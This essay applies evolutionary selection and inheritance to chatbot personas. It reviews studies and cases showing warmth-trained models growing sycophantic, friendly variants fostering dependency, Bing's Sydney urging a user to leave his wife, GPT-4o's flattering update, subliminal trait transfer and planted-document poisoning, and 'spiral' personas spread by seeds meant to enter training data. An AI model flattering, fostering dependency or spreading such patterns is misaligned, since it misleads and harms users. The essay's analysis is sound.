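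The 13 per cent figure does not measure retention, because people only said what they thought they would do straight after a single reply or conversation, and nobody checked whether they came back. The experiments also had no neutral version, because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people avoiding a chatbot that told them off, rather than seeking out one that flattered them.

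A warm manner often comes with agreement, at least when developers produce the warmth in an obvious way. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model factual questions, some of them medical.

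The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap grew to about 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and to nearly 12 when they said they were sad. Fine-tuning in general probably didn't cause the increase, because when the researchers trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies, error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. So they had not simply become less capable, and a company that relied on such tests would probably miss the problem.

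The fox experiments left it uncertain whether selecting for one trait changes others. Ibrahim and colleagues give much better evidence that traits are linked in chatbots, since their warm models also made more errors. But they trained models to be warm instead of choosing the warmest of several finished variants. Choosing would bring the same errors only if the variants differed in warmth for similar reasons. They also didn't measure whether users would return to the warm models, so the study shows what else selection for warmth might change, but not that such selection happens.

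Developers may be able to train models to be warm without the side effects. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, study a related problem: warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, or persuade to break their safety rules. They suspected that the training data might be responsible, so they rewrote it to make the users disagreeable and have the assistant respond warmly and de-escalate. They report improvements in experiments on four models. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no loss of safety on a standard set of harmful requests, so the effect may depend on the method of attack as well as on the data. If the link between warmth and its side effects depends on how developers produce the warmth, two companies could select equally hard for warmth and get quite different amounts of sycophancy.

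### Whether the liking lasts

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured attachment directly, and over a month instead of a single conversation. They trained a steering vector (a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity) to make Llama-3.1-70B seek a relationship with the user through humour, displays of emotion, talk about itself and signs of interest in the person. They added or subtracted the vector at different strengths to make five variants of the model, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly.

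In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of the variants. The participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the friendly variants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as people grew tired of the friendly variants and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have disappeared in a little over two more weeks, but nobody knows whether they would have.

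By contrast, participants were more attached to the friendly variants. Each week, they said how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher on average with the friendly variants, and the difference grew over the month. People who had used the friendly variants also wanted future AI companionship more than the others did, by about 6 points. However, they did not find the friendly variants any more helpful, and the trial found no benefit to their emotional or social health.

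Which variant wins therefore depends on what the company measures and when. First-day ratings would strongly favour friendliness, ratings after a month would favour it weakly, and helpfulness ratings wouldn't favour it at all. Retention is harder to predict because the trial set when participants used the chatbot, so it couldn't show who would have come back unprompted.

I suspect that retention would follow attachment more closely than liking. About 23 per cent of participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. The researchers call this a sign of dependency, and estimate that one more person shows the pattern for every 23 who use a friendly variant instead of a cold one. If such people keep returning, a company that selects on retention would go on favouring friendly variants after their ratings had dropped, and so would be selecting for attachment even if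 nobody there wanted to.

One measure of behaviour gave a less clear result. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. Moderately friendly variants got the most goodbyes, but the coldest also got many, and the overall difference between friendly and cold variants was not significant. Some people may say goodbye out of politeness, although goodbyes were considerably more common after a month of conversations than after a single conversation.

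The trial doesn't identify which trait selection would favour. All five variants came from the same network and were about equally coherent, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain people's attachment. But the vector changed humour, displays of emotion and self-disclosure together, and people might have become attached because of only one of them.

### Speed, memory and ability

Differences in retention can also come from things other than personality, such as response speed. Chai deliberately delayed its chatbot's replies and found that one extra second shortened conversations by 3 per cent and two seconds by 6 per cent. Letting the reward model choose from eight replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about 7 per cent. If producing the better reply took two seconds longer, the delay would cancel nearly all of that gain. A chatbot with a more appealing personality could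 therefore lose to a less appealing one that replies faster.

Changing the underlying model made a larger difference. When Chai replaced its own fine-tuned version of GPT-J with another, Pygmalion, conversations became about 16 per cent longer even without a reward model. Pygmalion may have produced better writing or been a more appealing companion, and the test can't separate these explanations.

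Kirk and colleagues found little evidence that memory makes people more attached to a chatbot. They let some of the models see the user's earlier conversations. Participants noticed, rating the memory of these models at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for models without access. But memory had no effect on how much they liked the chatbot and mostly no effect on attachment. Among models without access, friendly variants seemed more personalised than cold ones. Friendliness had a much larger effect than memory in this trial, though memory might matter more to someone who has used a chatbot for a year than to someone who has had twenty short conversations.

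### From one round to many

All these tests compare variants at a single point in their history, so later rounds of selection may not all have the same result. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, people liked the moderately friendly variant most and became most attached to it, while the friendliest put some of them off.

Suppose a company selects on these preferences. Friendliness runs from −1 to 1, the variants average 0, and users prefer the one at 0.5. With the same illustrative heritability of 0.5 as before, the next set of variants averages 0.25. If users keep preferring 0.5 and the company picks a variant at that level each time, the gain halves in every round, so the average reaches about 0.48 after five rounds and never passes 0.5. Biologists call selection that keeps a trait near an intermediate value stabilising selection. If the gain instead stayed at 0.25 per round,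 five rounds would take the average to 1.25, beyond the friendliest variant in the trial.

Commercial chatbots may already be fairly close to this point. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 was at about 0.28. As with Nettle's simulated songs, the trend alone doesn't show whether selection caused it.

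The level people prefer could also change. A month with a friendly variant increased people's desire for AI companionship, which is some evidence that chatbots change the preferences people use to choose between them. But many participants began to get bored, which would have the opposite effect. An A/B test can't predict either change because it only measures how people respond to existing variants now.

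The simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues had fixed tastes and could not get bored or leave. Irvine and colleagues hoped to use real users and train the language model and the reward model alternately on the latest conversations. Each round of users would then have influenced the chatbot that the next round met, but this was still a plan when they wrote.

A direct test could follow the design of the fox experiment, which had unselected animals for comparison. Researchers would start several lines from the same model and make a few variants in each round. They would build the next round from the variant with the best retention in half of the lines, and from a randomly picked variant in the other half. After five rounds, they would ask every model the same questions and measure how attached new users became to it. If the lines selected for retention had become more flattering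 than the random ones, by more than drift could explain, selection would be the likely cause. The experiment would also show how much of a winning variant's character its successor keeps, which none of these studies measured for models built by separate training.

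## How persona traits pass from one model to the next

A popular chatbot's successor may not keep the character that made it popular. How much of that character survives depends on what the company copies. The company can keep training the old model's weights, train a new model on the old model's answers, or reuse the written description of the character. Traits can also reach a successor without the company's planning, through public text or prompts that users carry from one product to another.

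If warmth is inherited, a successor built from a warm candidate should turn out warmer than one built from a cooler candidate. A resemblance between two models isn't enough to show inheritance, because the company may have set out to make both of them warm.

### Further training of the same weights

The most direct way to pass on traits is to continue training a finished model. The developer controls this completely. The successor starts as an exact copy of the old model, including habits that nobody has noticed, and how much of this it keeps depends on the later training.

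Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, followed such a process for six generations. Three lineages started from the same small Qwen model. In each generation, every lineage learned one new skill, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the model's own weights frozen. Each child started with its parent's adapter. Gilestro trained it on 300 examples of the new skill and 150 of older ones, then passed it to the next generation.

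Lineages that never merged with each other lost very little, and their accuracy on the first skill they had learned rose from 0.85 to 0.88. The 150 old examples probably helped, but Gilestro didn't test what happened without them. A company that retrains a chatbot to write better code without including any of its old conversations has no such protection against losing the chatbot's manner.

Other lineages had to average their adapter with another lineage's in every generation. They kept up for three generations, but then their accuracy across all six skills fell from 0.65 to 0.27. When they instead averaged with their own ancestor from three generations back, their accuracy ended at 0.66.

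Averaging two models' weights can hurt performance when the models have learned different conventions. In a separate test, Gilestro taught pairs of models to handle ambiguous requests in opposite ways, such as sorting a list in ascending or descending order. The merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on these requests, while each parent scored about 0.24. A persona includes many such conventions, like whether to open with praise or with the answer, so averaging a warm model and a curt one may not produce a moderately warm one. This is a guess, since the experiments tested skills and answer formats rather than manners.

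Gilestro culled no lineage in the main experiment, so it had inheritance but no selection. In another version, he replaced the weakest lineage with a copy of the strongest after every generation. This raised average accuracy early on but hardly changed the unmerged lineages' final accuracy (0.804 with culling and 0.796 without). By the end, all three lineages had learned the same six skills, in different orders. The experiment shows that a line of models can keep what it has learned, but it can't be used to estimate heritability, because the lineages had no lasting differences to pass on.

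### Family trees on Hugging Face

Developers share models on Hugging Face, a public website, and other developers fine-tune many of them and upload the results. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed the 1.86 million models on the site. Developers can tag a fine-tuned model with the name of the model it came from, and Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees. One tree, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, contained 147 models in five generations.

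The study used each model's metadata in place of DNA. This is a short record of details such as the model's licence, languages and task. Two models counted as similar if their records shared many terms, with rarer terms given more weight. The study compared samples of relatives because a single parent with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings.

Related models were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings were more like each other than like their parent, and random copying errors would produce the opposite. If each child differed from its parent by ten random errors, two siblings would usually differ from each other in about twenty places. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if many of the same changes happen to both.

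Laufer and colleagues call the mutations directed for this reason and because most changes went in one direction. The licence changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child links, typically from a restrictive one to a more permissive one. The researchers found an order for the twenty most common licences that 84 per cent of the changes followed. The task changed in 23 per cent of links, and 95 per cent of those changes followed a single order. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone.

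In the Price equation, changes like these are transmission bias. However, the study measured licences, languages and tasks, not personas, and a fine-tuned model can keep its parent's licence but none of its parent's personality. Software may also have made the siblings' records look alike, since about 30 per cent of the derived models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". If personas change as licences do, a new chatbot will resemble other new chatbots built with similar aims more than it resembles its predecessor.

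### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, the student model is trained only on the teacher's answers to prompts the developer chooses, and the developer can delete any answers it doesn't like. According to Gilestro, model-written text makes up over 98 per cent of the data in the documented cases of alignment training, which shapes how frontier models behave.

A student model can lose a teacher's rare habits through drift, without any selection against them. If the teacher does something in one answer out of 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. If the student then lacks the habit, the answers it writes to train the next model will lack it too.

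Adding text from outside the lineage can prevent the loss. In Gilestro's simplest mathematical model, the protection depends on how many outside examples each generation gets and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Ten per generation preserve 95 per cent of the outside source's diversity, even if the student also learns from a million model-written examples. This measure of diversity mostly reflects common items, and preserving rare ones takes far more outside examples. An item that occurs in one of every 10,000 outside examples needs about 10,000 such examples per generation, and even then has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing.

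Learning from several teachers can also dilute a trait. A student that learns equally from a model with a warmth of 8 and another with a warmth of 4 may end up near 6. If all the other models have a warmth of 4, two more rounds of equal mixing would reduce the lead from 2 points to half a point. Fleeming Jenkin raised the same problem against Darwin in 1867. He argued that if offspring are an average of their parents, a rare advantage halves with every cross and disappears before selection can establish it. Genes mostly avoid this because they pass on whole, but Gilestro argues that averaging the outputs of several models brings the problem back.

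### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, a student model can acquire an unwanted trait from its teacher even if the developer reads the teacher's answers and removes any that show the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes their experiment, in which a teacher that favoured a certain animal produced data that never mentioned the animal, and a student trained on the data came to favour it too. In the best-known version, the data contained only sequences of numbers.

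The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model before training mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent of answers with Qwen's default system prompt, and in up to 97.9 per cent when the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT in both training and testing.

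Cloud and colleagues theorised that teacher and student must start from the same weights for a trait to pass between them, because training on the teacher's outputs then pushes the student in the direction the teacher has already moved. Tang and colleagues tested this with versions of Pythia, a small open model, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and how much more likely those students became to name it.

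| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base therefore made a very large difference, although it wasn't necessary. The strongest results between different Pythia models tended to come from long training that damaged the student's language ability, which a company would be unlikely to accept.

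Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in roughly one direction, much like the vectors Kirk and colleagues used to make a chatbot friendlier. A student trained on the model's outputs learns a similar shift. Different models represent cats by different directions, so a shift that means "cat" in one may mean little in another. This account also helps to explain why some traits don't pass on. For four of the 16 animals Blank and colleagues tried, adding the animal's direction to the model had no effect, and the students didn't learn to like those four.

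Reading the numbers would not have revealed the preference, though in some models the frequency of each number carried part of it. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with a random draw, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect. In OLMo, another open model, they acquired only 5 to 36 per cent.

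Tang and colleagues also tried a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next word. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. A company can use this method on its own models but usually can't get a rival's full probabilities. Hidden traits should therefore pass more easily within a company than between companies, which would help keep lineages distinct.

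Researchers still dispute how dependable this channel is. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter, but Tang and colleagues did get it with full training in a small Pythia model, so it is not purely an artefact of adapters. Nief and colleagues also found that the rate of wolf answers fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent when they removed the system prompt used in training. Companies often rewrite their system prompts, so a trait acquired this way might disappear when the prompt is next edited.

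The trait a student inherits may also differ slightly from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes came to prefer something similar to what the teacher liked. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of this kind used teachers that loved owls, never ones that hated them, so a student may have inherited a preoccupation with owls rather than a love of them. The student of a warm chatbot might likewise become preoccupied with feelings without becoming kinder.

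Traits may even pass through the scores one model gives another. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports cases in which a student model picked up a trait from a judge model that only scored its attempts at unrelated tasks. The results were inconsistent, with a trait passing to one student and apparently moving in the opposite direction in another. If the effect holds up, an old chatbot could influence its successor just by scoring its answers. But most of this research concerns favourite animals, and nobody yet knows how well warmth or sycophancy would pass through data that show no sign of them.

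### Specifications, presets and system prompts

Written instructions are the easiest part of a persona to copy. A developer can give a new model the old system prompt in seconds and without error. Users also have some control, through custom instructions and presets, which are ready-made styles they choose from a menu. But the same words can have different effects on different models. An instruction to be warm may improve a curt model but make an already affectionate one unbearable, and a preset can keep its name through several models while its behaviour changes completely.

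Specifications also omit any trait that nobody has noticed and put into words, whereas continued training of the same weights can preserve such traits. If the old model's warmth came with flattery, a new model trained from scratch on a description of the warmth might not flatter, but one built from the old weights probably would.

A trait that comes from one model's system prompt can end up in the next model's weights. Many of the teacher models in the subliminal learning experiments favored a particular animal only because of a system prompt, and the student models acquired the preference even though they were never given that prompt. A company that trains a new model on an old model's conversations may similarly build the old instructions into the new model's weights, and deleting the prompt will not remove them.

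Training models to a written specification can make them very alike even when the heritability of their traits is zero. Suppose a company has two candidates with warmth scores of 4 and 8. It trains a successor from each to the same specification, and both successors score 7. The company's idea of the right character has survived, but the 4-point difference between the candidates has disappeared, so users who preferred the warmer one had no influence on the next generation's warmth.

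This changes if the company rewrites the specification to describe whichever candidate users preferred. The successor then inherits the difference through the text, even if it shares no weights with its predecessor. OpenAI says it carried some of GPT-4o's traits into later models. However it did so, this would count as inheritance, provided the later models would have been different if GPT-4o had been different.

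### Public text that enters later training

No single company controls what people post about chatbots, although each developer decides which parts of the internet to train on. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out mathematically what a later model inherits from such text. He models the process as a loop in which simple text generators learn from a public collection of documents and write new ones, some of which enter the collection that later generators learn from.

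His Theorem 3 concerns a learner that trains on many published texts to predict the next word as accurately as possible. The learner will end up with the pattern of next words in those texts if it can represent that pattern, and otherwise with the closest one it can represent. For example, if 70 per cent of published replies to a certain question begin with sympathy and 30 per cent with advice, a learner that can represent this pattern will give sympathy a probability of 70 per cent.

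The learner therefore inherits what people published, which may differ from what the earlier chatbots wrote. Suppose a chatbot gives warm and plain replies equally often, but its users post the warm ones twice as often. Two-thirds of the public replies will then be warm, and so will two-thirds of the next model's. If people keep the same posting habits, the share rises to 80 per cent in the following model and 89 per cent in the one after. This assumes that each model learns only from the previous one's posted replies and that developers don't adjust the result. If the later models always gave their most likely reply instead of varying their answers, all their replies would be warm.

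Riis also considers texts that enter the public record without being selected for quality. In the long run, such a record loses any structure too long for the simplest generators to reproduce, but a publication rule that rewards deeper structure can preserve it. A persona has long-range structure, such as when a chatbot keeps a promise it made thirty messages earlier. Recycling its conversations without selecting for quality might therefore preserve its catchphrases better than its consistency.

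Riis studied generators that choose each word based on the last few, and he doesn't claim that modern language models behave exactly this way. The theorem also applies better to pretraining than to a finished chatbot, whose character depends largely on post-training.

A small amount of text can change a model's behaviour. Gilestro cites research in which about 250 documents installed a rare behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the largest trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest. But researchers had planted those documents. Ordinary posts about a chatbot are less uniform, and many contradict each other.

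### Bing's Sydney

Sydney is the most famous case of a persona spreading through public text. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and users soon got it to reveal that its internal name was Sydney. In long conversations it could become emotional or hostile. It told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations, but by then transcripts, leaked instructions and many articles about Sydney were online.

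*Selection Pressures on LM Personas* reports that users later got LLaMA to produce Sydney. If so, the persona most likely reached LLaMA through public text, since Meta didn't build LLaMA from Bing's model. Microsoft could restrict the original Sydney, but it couldn't remove transcripts of Sydney's conversations from other companies' training data.

A model's ability to play Sydney on request is weaker evidence than it seems that the persona was passed on through training text. The user may describe Sydney in the request, and any capable model can play a jealous, lovestruck chatbot from a description. A better test would give models only the name and the date. Some models would have training text that ended before February 2023, and the others would have later text. Judges who didn't know which was which would compare the results with the original transcripts. If only the models with later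 text produced a recognisable Sydney, they must have learned the persona from that text.

Even a clear success would show only that models had learned a character they could play on request. LLaMA didn't greet ordinary users as Sydney. Similarly, many readers can imitate a character from a novel without their own personalities changing. Sydney would have descendants in the sense that matters here only if she had changed the default manner of later chatbots.

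### Prompts that users carry to other models

Developers have the least control over personas that users move themselves. A user can save a description of a favourite chatbot, or a set of old conversations, and paste it into a competitor's product. This takes seconds and requires no training.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mainly on Reddit, and found many users who said they had "awakened" a persona in ChatGPT. The personas had a lot in common, including a quasi-religious interest in spirals and recursion, claims to be conscious, and a fondness for alchemical symbols. Lopez calls them spiral personas. She found almost none before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o.

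Users spread these personas with "seeds" and "spores". Seeds are short prompts meant to bring out a persona of this type in someone else's chatbot. Spores are longer files that define one particular persona so that it can reappear in a new conversation or on another company's model. Users also posted manifestos written by the personas, and Lopez found that many of these were explicitly meant to get into the training data of future models.

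The copying seems fairly loose. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5 and got the right sort of persona about half the time. She also gave several models a message from one persona, written entirely in symbols, and asked them to translate it. Most of the translations mentioned cycles, freedom of thought and community, but the details varied widely. One model translated the message as a note about keeping human imagination safe, and another replied that it didn't look like anything to it. Lopez concluded that the symbols conveyed some meaning, but rather inaccurately.

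Her evidence comes from one person's search of public accounts, so it can't show how common spiral personas are or how often people tried a seed that failed. She also judged for herself whether a seed had worked, without trying ordinary mystical prompts for comparison. If those worked just as well, the seeds would not have copied anything specific.

A more basic problem is that the personas may resemble each other without any copying. Many came from GPT-4o, which Lopez thinks was almost the only model to produce them unprompted. She also connects them with the "spiritual bliss" state reported in some of Anthropic's Claude models, in which conversations drift into mystical themes. If she is right that this is the same phenomenon, the tendency to bring up spirals could come from something the models share, and the seeds may do little more than trigger it.

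In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas argues that the thing being copied is a pattern of information, not the persona. He compares the pattern to a virus, which can't act by itself, and treats the persona as a symptom that appears when a model reads the pattern. A pattern could therefore spread at users' expense even if the persona it produced was sincere and kind.

Douglas expects the route of transmission to affect how harmful a pattern becomes. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship needs its user to stay well enough to keep talking. One that spreads through posts needs the user to function only while they are posting, and one that spreads through training data doesn't need the user at all after the upload. He predicted that distinct strains would appear for different routes, and wrote that personas still looking uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection.

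Douglas also says the comparison might fail because users can freely mix parts of different personas, so a strain may not stay recognisable for long, and because companies replace the underlying models within months. He suggests that developers may get better results by changing how a chatbot remembers past conversations, or how readily it takes on a character that a user defines, than by suppressing particular personas. Neither change would affect openly available models that people run on their own computers.

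### Estimating heritability

None of these studies estimates the heritability of warmth, flattery or any other persona trait. The closest figure comes from Tang and colleagues' experiments with numbers. If their teachers named the chosen animal nearly every time, as some did, about a third of the difference between a biased and an unbiased teacher reappeared in typical students built from the same model. Almost none of it did when the student's model had different starting weights and a different order of training text. These figures describe a trivial preference in a very small model, but they show how much heritability can depend on how a company builds a model's successors.

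A straight line is the simplest way to describe the inheritance of a trait:

successor's warmth = a + h² × parent's warmth

Here h² is heritability, and *a* is the warmth the company would give any successor regardless of its parent. We can't separate the two using released chatbots, because each usually has only one main successor. Suppose a model with a warmth of 7 is followed by one with a warmth of 6. The new model may have inherited all of its parent's warmth, with the company then removing one point (h² = 1, *a* = −1). It may have inherited none, with the company aiming for 6 from the start (h² = 0, *a* = 6). Or it may have inherited half, with the company adding 2.5 points (h² = 0.5, *a* = 2.5).

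Pooling models from several companies doesn't solve the problem, because a company that likes warm chatbots will tend to produce warm parent models and warm successors even if nothing passes between them. Biologists face the same difficulty when relatives share an environment, so they raise the offspring of different parents under the same conditions.

Researchers could do this with chatbots. They would make ten variants of one model with different levels of warmth, which Kirk and colleagues' steering vector would make easier, and build a successor from each in the same way. They would then give all twenty models the same new conversations and have raters score the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The heritability would be the slope of the best-fit line relating the successors' scores to their parents'. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment for each channel, because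 continuing to train a model's weights could give a very different result from training a new model on its answers.

The parents should differ a lot. If the standard deviation of their warmth were 1 and the successors' scatter around the regression line were 0.87, ten pairs would give a heritability estimate with a standard error of about 0.29, too large to distinguish a heritability of 0.5 reliably from zero. If the parents' standard deviation were 3 and the scatter stayed the same, the error would fall to about 0.10. The raters also need to score many conversations per model, because noise in the parents' scores makes the line less steep. If a fifth of the apparent variance among the parents were noise, a true heritability of 0.5 would look like 0.4.

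The result could change the forecast for chatbots. In the earlier example, where heritability was 0.5, five rounds of choosing the warmest of ten variants raised average warmth by 3.85 points. With a heritability of 0.1, the same five rounds would raise it by only 0.77 points. A modest edit to the specification could undo that gain in a single release.

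## The GPT-4o record, from variant tests to retirement

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and removed it in February 2026. In the model's last year, OpenAI tested variants on users, released one that flattered them too much, and withdrew it within days. It then retired the whole model, brought it back after protests, and retired it again. OpenAI, its employees and journalists have described much of this in detail. The evidence for variation and selection is strong, but for inheritance it consists mainly of a few sentences from OpenAI.

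### Spring 2025: the variant called HH

OpenAI was choosing variants by users' preferences well before the flattering update. In August 2024 it released a new version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users tended to prefer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company couldn't say exactly how the new answers differed from the old ones. Selecting a variant this way is close to what Darwin called unconscious selection.

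For the April 2025 update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The engineers were trying to improve the model's science, coding and intuition, so the variation was far from blind.

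GPT-4o's flattery was unintended and may have come from a combination of changes. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. In April these included better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. One of the changes added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This resembles epistasis in biology, where a gene's effect depends on which other genes are present.

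OpenAI then selected in stages, first keeping the handful of candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then giving them to samples of users in A/B tests. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says, less specifically, that the users who tried the update seemed to like it. It lists ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the things it measures in such tests.

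HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in its praise. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees said the team opened a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, some people at OpenAI knew what they were selecting. Either way, OpenAI put the favourable user data ahead of the team's concerns, which Willison considers the biggest mistake of the launch.

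OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Complaints began at once, and one user got it to write that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

HH could win its A/B test and still meet such hostility because the test averaged over everyone in it, including people who never post about chatbots, while the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Tastes can also change with time, and *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI withdrew HH because of its behavior, not because users had stopped coming back. It had been the default for only about four days, so nobody knows whether it would have kept more users over a month.

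It is also unknown how much of HH's flattery came from choosing it over the other finished variants. OpenAI's teams concluded that training, which came before any A/B test, had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Suppose flattery averaged 4 on a ten-point scale before the update, the five finalists scored 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and HH was the 8. Training would have added 2.8 points on average, and choosing HH another 1.2. If all five had scored 8, the choice would have added nothing. Separating the two effects requires the losing candidates' scores, which neither OpenAI's post-mortems nor the Times investigation includes.

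### The flattering version that stayed

OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also too flattering. Sam Altman wrote after HH's release that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. The company didn't go back further, because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding.

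In Elliott Sober's terms, this was selection *for* ability and selection *of* sycophancy. Managers deliberately kept GG in service, without an A/B test, because it wrote better code, and its flattery stayed with it. This is the clearest example in the record of a trait benefiting from its association with another.

GG remained the default for about a hundred days, until GPT-5 replaced it. OpenAI lists only one change to GPT-4o in that period, to its instructions about generating images. As far as the release notes show, the GPT-4o that users fought to keep in August was GG, which OpenAI's chief executive had found too flattering.

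The resemblance between HH and GG doesn't show that HH inherited its flattery from GG. OpenAI describes its post-training as starting from a pretrained base model. If the April update started there too, HH did not inherit GG's finished weights. It could still have inherited training data, reward signals and other parts of the training process. OpenAI also says that people or existing models write the ideal responses used in fine-tuning, so an older GPT-4o may have written examples for a newer one, though the company doesn't say whether this happened.

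HH influenced later models by making OpenAI more careful. The company promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. This made later models less like HH than they might otherwise have been, which is the reverse of inheritance.

### August 2025: withdrawal and return

GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025 and, as 9to5Mac notes, replaced GPT-4o and several reasoning models as ChatGPT's default. Apple's products also switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 for the requests they sent to ChatGPT. For most users, OpenAI or Apple made the choice between the two personas.

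GPT-5 was less quick to agree with users and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman promised "ample notice" before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

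GPT-4o's return was a fairly pure case of selection for survival, because users' preferences brought back a model that OpenAI had already retired. It wasn't inheritance, although it gave OpenAI more time to learn from the model.

On 15 August, eight days after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. In the announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous GPT-5 personality. The change would take up to a day to reach everyone. OpenAI changed an existing model's manner to suit its users, without needing a new generation of models, which in Boyd and Richerson's terms is guided variation.

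Other users wanted less warmth. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in responses. A model with hundreds of millions of users will always have some who want it warmer and others who just want the answer.

### Later versions and presets

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition. He told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. But the same month, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

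GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes its Instant version, the company's most-used model, as warmer. The changes to ChatGPT's manner after that did not all go in one direction:

| Date | Model | Change as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer and friendlier |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational (new system prompt) |
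| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded in tone |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teaser-style phrases |
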